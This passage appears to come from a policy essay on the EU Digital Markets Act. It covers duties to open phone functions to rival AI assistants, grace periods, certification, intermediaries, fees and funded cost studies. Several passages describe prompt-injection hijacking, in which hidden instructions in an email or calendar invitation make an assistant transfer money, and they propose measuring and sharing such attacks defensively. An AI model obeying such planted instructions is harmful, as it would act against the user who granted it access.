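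Scott Morton also predicts that guaranteed access will attract AI start-ups and investors to Europe. American companies receive 61% of the world's AI start-up funding and EU companies 6%, so Europe has room to grow. Nobody can test the prediction yet, because Google does not have to open most of the features until August 2027.

### When the product never arrives

Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that often criticises the DMA, draws the opposite conclusion from Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI. He argues in ICLE's *Apple's EU Siri AI Delay Shows DMA Reducing Competition, Auer Says* (2026) that Apple was about to enter a highly competitive market with a serious new product, and that the DMA has left iPhone users in the EU with one fewer assistant to choose from. He calls removing a competitor "the opposite of contestability", where contestability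 is the ability of newcomers to challenge established companies.

Besides Siri AI, ICLE lists delays to Gemini, Google's AI summaries in search and Meta's social network Threads. Google (2025) told the Commission that uncertainty about the rules had held up AI Mode, its AI-powered search, for months.

The number of assistants is an incomplete measure of competition, though Auer is right that a product nobody can use does not compete. If Apple launched Siri AI and denied competitors access to the functions it uses, iPhone users would have one more assistant, but the others would be at a greater disadvantage. Siri AI also runs partly on Google's models, so it adds less variety than an assistant built on independent technology.

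Auer and Scott Morton disagree mostly about how fragile the market is. If OpenAI, Anthropic and others compete as intensely as Auer believes, Europeans lose a convenient product but still have several good alternatives, and the case for intervening early would be weaker. If the market is about to tip, as Scott Morton fears, a delay of a year or two may be worth accepting to keep it open.

Auer also objected that the Commission had demanded access without the safeguards Apple proposed. A month later, the final Android decision included a certification scheme, which partly addressed that objection for Android. Scott Morton dismissed Apple's privacy concerns because users ask for an assistant that reads their emails, and because Apple can set standards for companies that want access. The first reason does not apply to hijacking, since a user who lets an assistant read emails has not agreed to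 let a stranger's email control it.

### What the DMA has changed so far

The best measurement of a DMA effect concerns online maps. In January 2024, Google stopped linking the map in its desktop search results to Google Maps for users in the EU, to comply with the DMA's ban on favouring its own services. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2026) compared 25 EU countries with countries outside the EU before and after the change.

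Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" each rose by more than 21% in the EU relative to other countries. Total visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, so most users were apparently looking for another way to reach the same service. The average visit became about 5% shorter, and the share of visitors who left within ten seconds rose by 16%.

Competitors gained almost nothing. Visits to Microsoft's Bing Maps did not increase. Searches for Apple Maps may have risen by about 28%, but that increase equaled less than 0.2% of the searches for Google Maps and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. In France, Mappy, a local service, had drawn more searches than Google Maps. After the change, searches for Mappy fell slightly and Google Maps overtook it.

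Google had removed its own advantage in maps but given competitors nothing they could use, since it did not show their maps or ask users to choose a service. Pape and Rossi think a choice screen might have worked better, and cite research in which Google's share of search fell after regulators in the EU, Russia and Turkey had lifted Google's restrictions on preinstalling competitors. The Android decision goes further, because it lets competing assistants do things they could not do before. Still, the maps result suggests that people may stay with Gemini even when other assistants work equally well.

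The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) was much more positive about the DMA as a whole. It called the law "fit for purpose" after two years and proposed no changes. The benefits it listed included new app stores, messaging services that can exchange messages with WhatsApp, and more than 40 companies that use new ways to transfer data. It also reported that smaller browsers had gained users because phones now ask people to choose a browser.

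*The EU's Digital Markets Act* (Markeviciute, 2026) cites browser figures from the Commission's supporting document. Aloha reported 250% more new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. Both browsers started from a small share of the market, though, and the percentages alone don't show how much the leading browsers lost. Markeviciute found no quantified comparison of costs and benefits in the document's 83 pages. Independent figures are also needed because the Commission enforces the law it was evaluating.

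CCIA, a trade association whose members include Apple and Google, complained that the European Commission's review of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) had not sufficiently analysed unintended harm, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC's unbalanced evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (2026). Feasey and colleagues had criticised both sides two months earlier. They found that, with so little public evidence available, people were debating the DMA's merits "in largely rhetorical terms". Gatekeepers have most of the relevant data but little reason to publish anything that weakens their case. Feasey and colleagues want the Commission to require gatekeepers to report this data in time for the next review in 2029.

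### Who paid for the cost estimates

Technology companies or their associations funded several of the most widely quoted estimates of the DMA's cost. Feasey and colleagues name the trade association behind the largest current estimate, which CCIA's *EU Regulators Must Address DMA's Wider Economic Impact* (2025) presented as the result of an independent study. The funding of the other three estimates appears in Brussels Signal's *'EU's Digital Markets Act makes internet worse,' most Europeans say* (2025), in Washington Examiner's *EU regulation fails to provide economic benefits for consumers, study shows* (2025) and in *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a research group that campaigns against corporate power.

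| Study | Main claim | Who paid | Source for the funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Economic Research, losses of European businesses | Between €8.5 billion and €114 billion in revenue a year | CCIA | Feasey and colleagues |
| Nextrade Group, survey of 5,000 consumers | Six in ten have to search longer than before | CCIA | Brussels Signal |
| Analysis Group, app prices | Very little evidence that consumers benefit | Apple | Washington Examiner |
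| ECIPE, forecast made before the law was proposed | 2 million jobs and €85 billion of GDP lost | Google | SOMO |

Company funding is a reason to doubt these studies, though not proof that they are wrong, and their methods give further reasons. Feasey and colleagues call the estimates of business losses "highly assumption-driven", and the highest figure in the first row is 13 times the lowest. Google quoted only the highest figure when it told the Commission that the cost could be "up to €114 billion". Feasey and colleagues also noticed that the Nextrade survey appeared to offer only negative answers to a question about people's experience since 2024.

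The survey's claim about longer searches matches Pape and Rossi's data on maps, which a French public research agency helped fund. The app-price study reported that the commissions developers paid Apple fell by 10 percentage points. If prices did not fall, developers may have kept the difference. That would disappoint consumers, but it could help small app companies, which the DMA is also meant to protect.

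Feasey and colleagues' project received support from Apple, Google and Amazon, but also from competitors such as Mozilla and DuckDuckGo and from several regulators. This mix makes bias towards one side less likely.

None of these estimates is about AI assistants. To value the delay to Siri AI, a researcher would need to know how much Europeans would have used it and what they used instead. Even the basic data for estimating the benefits of the Android decision will not exist until competitors have had access for some time.

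### From patents and maps to AI

The licensing studies are evidence against the fear that companies will stop inventing as soon as they have to share anything. But the authorities mostly made companies share patents, which matter less to most software companies than being first. An order to publish every new model's weights would take away far more, and would do so with each release.

Sharing has helped newcomers most. Economists who study innovation count this as a success, but it is less clearly good for safety because additional developers bring risks. The Bell case suggests that newcomers need both technology and access. If so, adding a law that required AI companies to share weights to the present access rules could bring in far more newcomers than either measure alone.

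These researchers measured patents, citations, investment and website visits. None looked at safety or how long companies tested their products. The renewal of a German patent shows only that its owner considered the invention worth the fee, which could be true of a poisonous dye. A 17% increase in citations could come from companies that tested their products carefully or from companies that rushed them.

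The closest thing to evidence on testing is Google's statement to the Commission that about 3,000 people, mostly engineers, had worked for two years on the DMA's rules about combining personal data. Some of them might otherwise have tested new products, but others might have designed advertisements, and Google may have hired some for this work.

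## Ways to share that leave time for testing

The Bell settlement opened patents but left the telephone network closed, whereas the DMA opens the phone itself and doesn't cover patents. An access duty also has to set when access starts, who may use it, what form it takes and what it costs. The table compares seven options with simple release-day sharing, under which every competitor gets the function directly and for free at the same time as the owner's product.

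| Design choice | Owner's testing window | Exclusive period | Parties that hold the function | Main cost to competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts at internal use | Ends when staff get the function | None | The same, but sooner | None for rivals |
| Small betas exempt | Same, plus a trial with real users | A few weeks, among few users | The same after the beta | Small if the beta is capped |
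| 12-week grace period | The same, or shorter | 12 weeks | Only the owner at first | Users may settle on the owner's assistant |
| Certification of recipients | The same | None for certified rivals | Those that pass | The certifier may shut out safe rivals |
| Intermediary layer | Longer if the layer must be ready at launch | None | More assistants, none with direct control | Rivals can do only what the layer supports |
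| Paid licence | Depends on the kind of fee | None | Fewer | Fees deter small developers |
| Exemption for dangerous functions | Longer if the owner must also stop | None if the owner must also stop | None until the danger is gone | A pretext for exclusion if the owner need not stop |

None of the seven ways involves handing over technology, so none changes the capability gap directly. Over several years, a long exclusive period could widen the owner's lead by giving it more users to learn from, and licence fees could do so by funding more research.

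### Staff trials and small betas

A duty to share that starts at commercial release lets the owner test for as long as it likes, but the owner may dispute what counts as a release. It could call a function a preview, put it on millions of phones and share nothing. Starting the duty at internal use would prevent this, but the owner could no longer try the function privately with staff before sharing it, and competitors' customers could run into faults that the trial would have caught. A better rule would treat a preview as a release once it passes a certain number of users.

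The size of the beta can depend on how rare the faults are. Suppose an assistant pays the wrong person once in every 50,000 tasks, and each beta user gives it five tasks a week for eight weeks. With 1,000 users, the beta covers 40,000 tasks and has a 55% chance of revealing the fault. With 10,000 users, the chance is above 99.9%. Ten thousand people are a tiny share of Europe's phone users, so competitors would lose very little. A small beta is less likely to reveal hijacking, because criminals have little reason to attack a few thousand people.

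An owner could abuse the exemption by running one beta after another, or by inviting reviewers whose videos advertise the function. A limit on total users and weeks for each function would prevent repeated betas. Letting competitors run betas of the same size would offset much of the publicity. The Commission has not treated betas consistently. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None* points out that the Apple decision set beta milestones for individual features, while the April 2026 draft for Android did not do so systematically.

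### A 12-week grace period

A grace period reserves a new function for the owner's product for a fixed time after release. Suppose that by 4 January 2027 a phone company has built a new way for its assistant to operate apps. It tests the function for 12 weeks, releases it on 29 March and opens it to competitors on 21 June.

The release-date model shows what the owner gains. As before, the function earns the owner €4 million a week while the owner has no competitors and €1 million a week after they arrive, until newer products replace the function in week 52. This time, competitors cannot get around the closed access point.

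| Rule | Best testing time | Weeks alone on the market | Expected cost of harm | Profit before development costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to share | 6.4 weeks | 45.6 | €16 million | €166 million |
| 12-week grace period | 12.0 weeks | 12 | €4 million | €72 million |
| Release-day sharing | 12.0 weeks | 0 | €4 million | €36 million |

The grace period doubles the owner's profit compared with release-day sharing. It gives the owner no reason to hurry, because the 12 weeks start whenever the function launches. A function that costs €50 million to develop would lose €14 million under release-day sharing but gain €22 million with the grace period, so the owner would build it.

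The result changes if competitors will be able to offer the function on their own by week 20. Any launch after week 8 would then shorten the owner's 12 weeks without competition, so the owner would do best to launch in week 8. That is later than without a duty to share, but four weeks earlier than under release-day sharing.

A competitor loses potential customers during the grace period. Suppose ten million people try the function in its first year, four million of them in the first 12 weeks, and half of those four million never try another assistant. The competitor can then win at most eight million people instead of ten. However, if it gets documentation and a test version on 29 March, it has 12 weeks to test its own assistant, whereas under release-day sharing it might have rushed to be ready for the owner's launch.

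Repeated grace periods could hurt competitors more than a single one. An owner that added a new ability every 12 weeks would always have one that nobody else had. The law could allow one grace period for a feature such as screen automation and require the owner to share all later additions on release day.

Users of the owner's assistant get the function in March and bear the risk of any faults the tests missed. People who prefer another assistant wait until June, but by then the owner has had 12 weeks to repair the access point. If an attacker learns to hijack the function in April, the attack reaches only the owner's customers, and the owner can look for the cause without help from competitors.

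The main objection is that the owner will use the time to capture the market. The European Commission refused Apple's 18 months for this reason, describing them as an illegal exemption that might have entrenched Apple in a new sector. Scott Morton's warning that the market could tip supports this objection.

Twelve weeks is less than a sixth of what Apple asked for, and the early test version would reduce the damage. But the owner would get the 12 weeks whether or not it fixed anything. The DMA's integrity exception could hardly justify a fixed grace period, because the exception covers only strictly necessary measures and the grace period would apply to harmless functions too. So the EU would probably have to change the law. ICLE has made a narrower request, for gatekeepers to get more time to design and market-test the access they give to outsiders. That would help most with functions already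 on sale, where a fixed deadline can cut testing short.

### Who decides which assistants are safe

Under certification, only assistants that pass a test get access, and the owner's testing window stays the same. But if every new function required a new certificate, a four-week assessment could give the owner up to four weeks of exclusive use each time. A certificate should therefore cover later functions unless they bring a new kind of risk.

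In the 2025 Apple decision, the Commission refused to let an owner decide whom to trust with access. Without verifiability, it wrote, "the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power", as Wolters Kluwer quotes. It also set four conditions for any integrity measure:

- The measure must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with transparent and non-discriminatory criteria.
- It must apply equally to the gatekeeper's own services.
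- Outsiders must be able to verify it.
- The gatekeeper must notify the Commission at least four weeks before introducing it.

The Android certification scheme of 2026 is hard to reconcile with the third condition. It requires assistants to have "advanced reasoning capabilities". A Wolters Kluwer article objects that such criteria are not testable metrics, so supervising them will take slow human review. Google can also suspend a certified assistant, and the decision sets no clear legal standard for the evidence required. The article compares this power to Play Protect, Google's security system for Android apps, which has a record of false alarms.

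This criticism is a good argument against putting Google in charge, but it doesn't show that certification is unnecessary. Users cannot tell whether an assistant resists hidden instructions. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing, proposes tiers of access and would let users grant or refuse access and change their minds later. Apple doubts that people can understand and manage permanent, overlapping permissions for several apps. Even informed consent does not make an assistant secure, since an attacker can hijack one that the user chose carefully.

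An independent certifier has no competing product to protect, and it could put Gemini through the same test as its competitors. The Android scheme includes independent certifiers, but Google approves them, so they may hesitate to pass too many of Google's competitors. The Commission could appoint the certifiers instead and publish how many applications each one rejects, its reasons, and how long it takes to decide. Competitors could then spot unfair treatment and complain. The certifiers would know less about Android than Google's engineers do, so Google would still have to supply technical evidence.

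Google has a similar role under the decision on search data. According to the European Commission, Google may assess whether a particular recipient poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks before sharing anything with it. An early check is easier to justify for search data because nobody can take back leaked data, whereas Google can switch off an assistant's access to a phone.

These safeguards have not satisfied Google, which is challenging both decisions in court on privacy and security grounds, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

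### Safety as a reason to exclude rivals

An exemption for dangerous functions would let an owner withhold a function from competitors if tests showed it could do serious harm. But a dominant company could call a function dangerous whenever it wanted to keep it to itself.

Google's past conduct gives some support to this fear. Android's AppSearch system lets an assistant search the data of many apps in one place. According to Scott Morton, Google limited it to the default assistant, a role only one assistant can hold at a time. Google could defend that limit as a privacy measure, since fewer companies would see the data, but it also kept every competitor out while Gemini held the role. Scott Morton adds that platforms have used permissions and warnings to defeat users' choices before.

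In the release-date example, the owner earns €3 million more in a week without competitors. If a false claim shuts them out for four weeks while the owner's own assistant keeps the function, the owner gains €12 million. If regulators would catch one false claim in four, only a fine above €48 million would deter it. But if the owner also has to switch off its own assistant's access, it gains nothing from the claim and loses €1 million in sales each week.

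The best reply to the objection is therefore to apply the exemption to everyone. If a function is dangerous whichever company offers it, the owner's product should not have it either. The owner can then keep testing without gaining a period of exclusive use, though users have to wait for the function. The DMA already permits this before a launch.

When a danger comes from one careless assistant, the owner could suspend that assistant, for example for 14 days, without also stopping the careful ones. An independent body would have to confirm the evidence before the suspension could continue. Fourteen days is long enough to stop an attack but too short to win over most of a competitor's customers.

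### An intermediary in place of direct access

An intermediary such as Apple's proposed Trusted System Agent could let more assistants use a function without controlling other apps directly. It could also record which assistant requested each action. These records would make it easier to decide who pays for an accident, which would give each developer a stronger reason to test.

The owner has to build and test the intermediary before rivals can use it. If the intermediary must be ready on launch day, the launch may be delayed, which would give the owner more time to test everything else. If the owner may launch first and add the intermediary later, as Apple proposed, the owner has exclusive use of the new function until then.

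Apple argues that developers would then compete on the quality of their AI instead of on privileged access. But competitors could offer only functions that the intermediary supports. Apple also maintains that the law does not require access for uses that the gatekeeper does not pursue itself. Together, this limit and Apple's reading of the law would let Apple decide which new functions its competitors could offer. If another company invented an assistant that could compare prices across five shopping apps at once, that company might have to wait until Siri AI could do the same.

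A regulator could answer part of this objection by making the owner's own assistant use the same intermediary and measuring the results. Suppose the regulator runs 1,000 ordinary tasks through each assistant. If the intermediary refuses 20 of Siri AI's requests and 150 of a competitor's, Apple should have to explain the difference. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Apple decision already set figures for the speed and delay of wireless links. Comparable figures for AI are harder to define because assistants word their requests differently.

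An intermediary also concentrates risk. It could protect all the assistants from a known attack with a single update, but an attacker who got past it could reach every assistant's users.

### Charging for access

Article 6(7) requires free access. Apple objects that competitors would get technology they did not develop, including on-device models that cost billions of dollars, and would bear little responsibility if something went wrong. A fee would let the owner recover some of its investment, but the fee's effect on testing depends on how competitors pay it.

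Suppose competitors in the example pay a weekly fee to use the function, which raises the owner's income from €1 million to €2 million a week. The owner's profit rises from €36 million to €78 million, but its most profitable testing time falls from 12 weeks to 9.2, because each week of delay costs it licence income as well as sales. If competitors instead pay one fixed sum, regardless of when the function launches, the owner earns more and still tests for 12 weeks.

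Any fee discourages small developers, the group that benefited most from Bell's free patents, and a dominant company could set a price that nobody can afford. The usual remedy is to regulate the price, as the Commission does for search data with a set formula. That formula is hard to apply to phone functions because nobody sells access to screen automation, so there is no market price for comparison. Price regulation would also displease critics such as ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, which already regards the Android measures as public-utility regulation.

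### Sharing safety findings without capabilities

Developers could share what they learn about dangers without sharing the functions themselves. If Google discovered that a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation makes Gemini transfer money, it could send other developers the attack, the test that revealed it and the fix. Google would keep its exclusive period, and the capability gap and the number of assistants would stay about the same.

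Shared findings make each week of testing more productive. Suppose they raise the rate at which testing finds faults, λ in the release-date model, from 0.25 to 0.35. Under release-day sharing, the developer then tests for 9.5 weeks instead of 12, and the expected cost of the remaining faults falls from €4 million to €2.9 million. The product is safer despite the shorter testing window, so raising the rate could be more useful than a rule that only protects the window's length.

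Criminals could use the same findings. Developers can reduce that risk by sending the findings privately to the affected companies and publishing them only after a repair. Companies may be reluctant to help competitors, so a regulator could make reporting a condition of access to the phone, for the owner as well as everyone else. Partial protection may also tempt developers to take more risks, as in the race model of Stafford and colleagues.

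Small developers would benefit most from shared findings, because they cannot afford large teams of testers. But they would still need access to the phone, so sharing findings works better alongside a duty to give access than as a replacement for it.

### Agreements to test for longer

Developers could also agree not to release a new kind of assistant until it has had, for example, 12 weeks of testing, so that none of them would lose its place by waiting. In Gan's model of three laboratories, such a common rule removes most of the incentive to hurry. The agreement would not require anyone to share functions or technology. The drawback is that customers would have to wait for every company's product at the same time, which is why such agreements are suspect under competition law.

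Companies can publicly support slower AI development without having made an agreement, since each leader could have reached the same opinion alone. A signed promise to delay releases would be much stronger evidence of an agreement between competitors, so companies have good reason to be careful about signing one.

Governments could exempt safety agreements from competition law, or regulators could issue guidance on what companies may do together. An exemption could also protect talks about prices or which company launches first, which have little to do with safety. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies that they may exchange attack reports and test methods, provided each decides on its own when to release. Companies would still face some legal risk under this guidance, because US regulators' guidance does not stop customers from suing.

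A government could instead require the tests by law. Competitors would not need to agree on anything, and newcomers would have to follow the same rule. A fixed testing period would be too long for a minor change and perhaps too short for an assistant that can spend money, so the law should require a test result instead, such as a maximum success rate for hijacking attacks. Regulators would have to update the test attacks regularly, since Anthropic's browser assistant did well against one set and much worse against a harder one.
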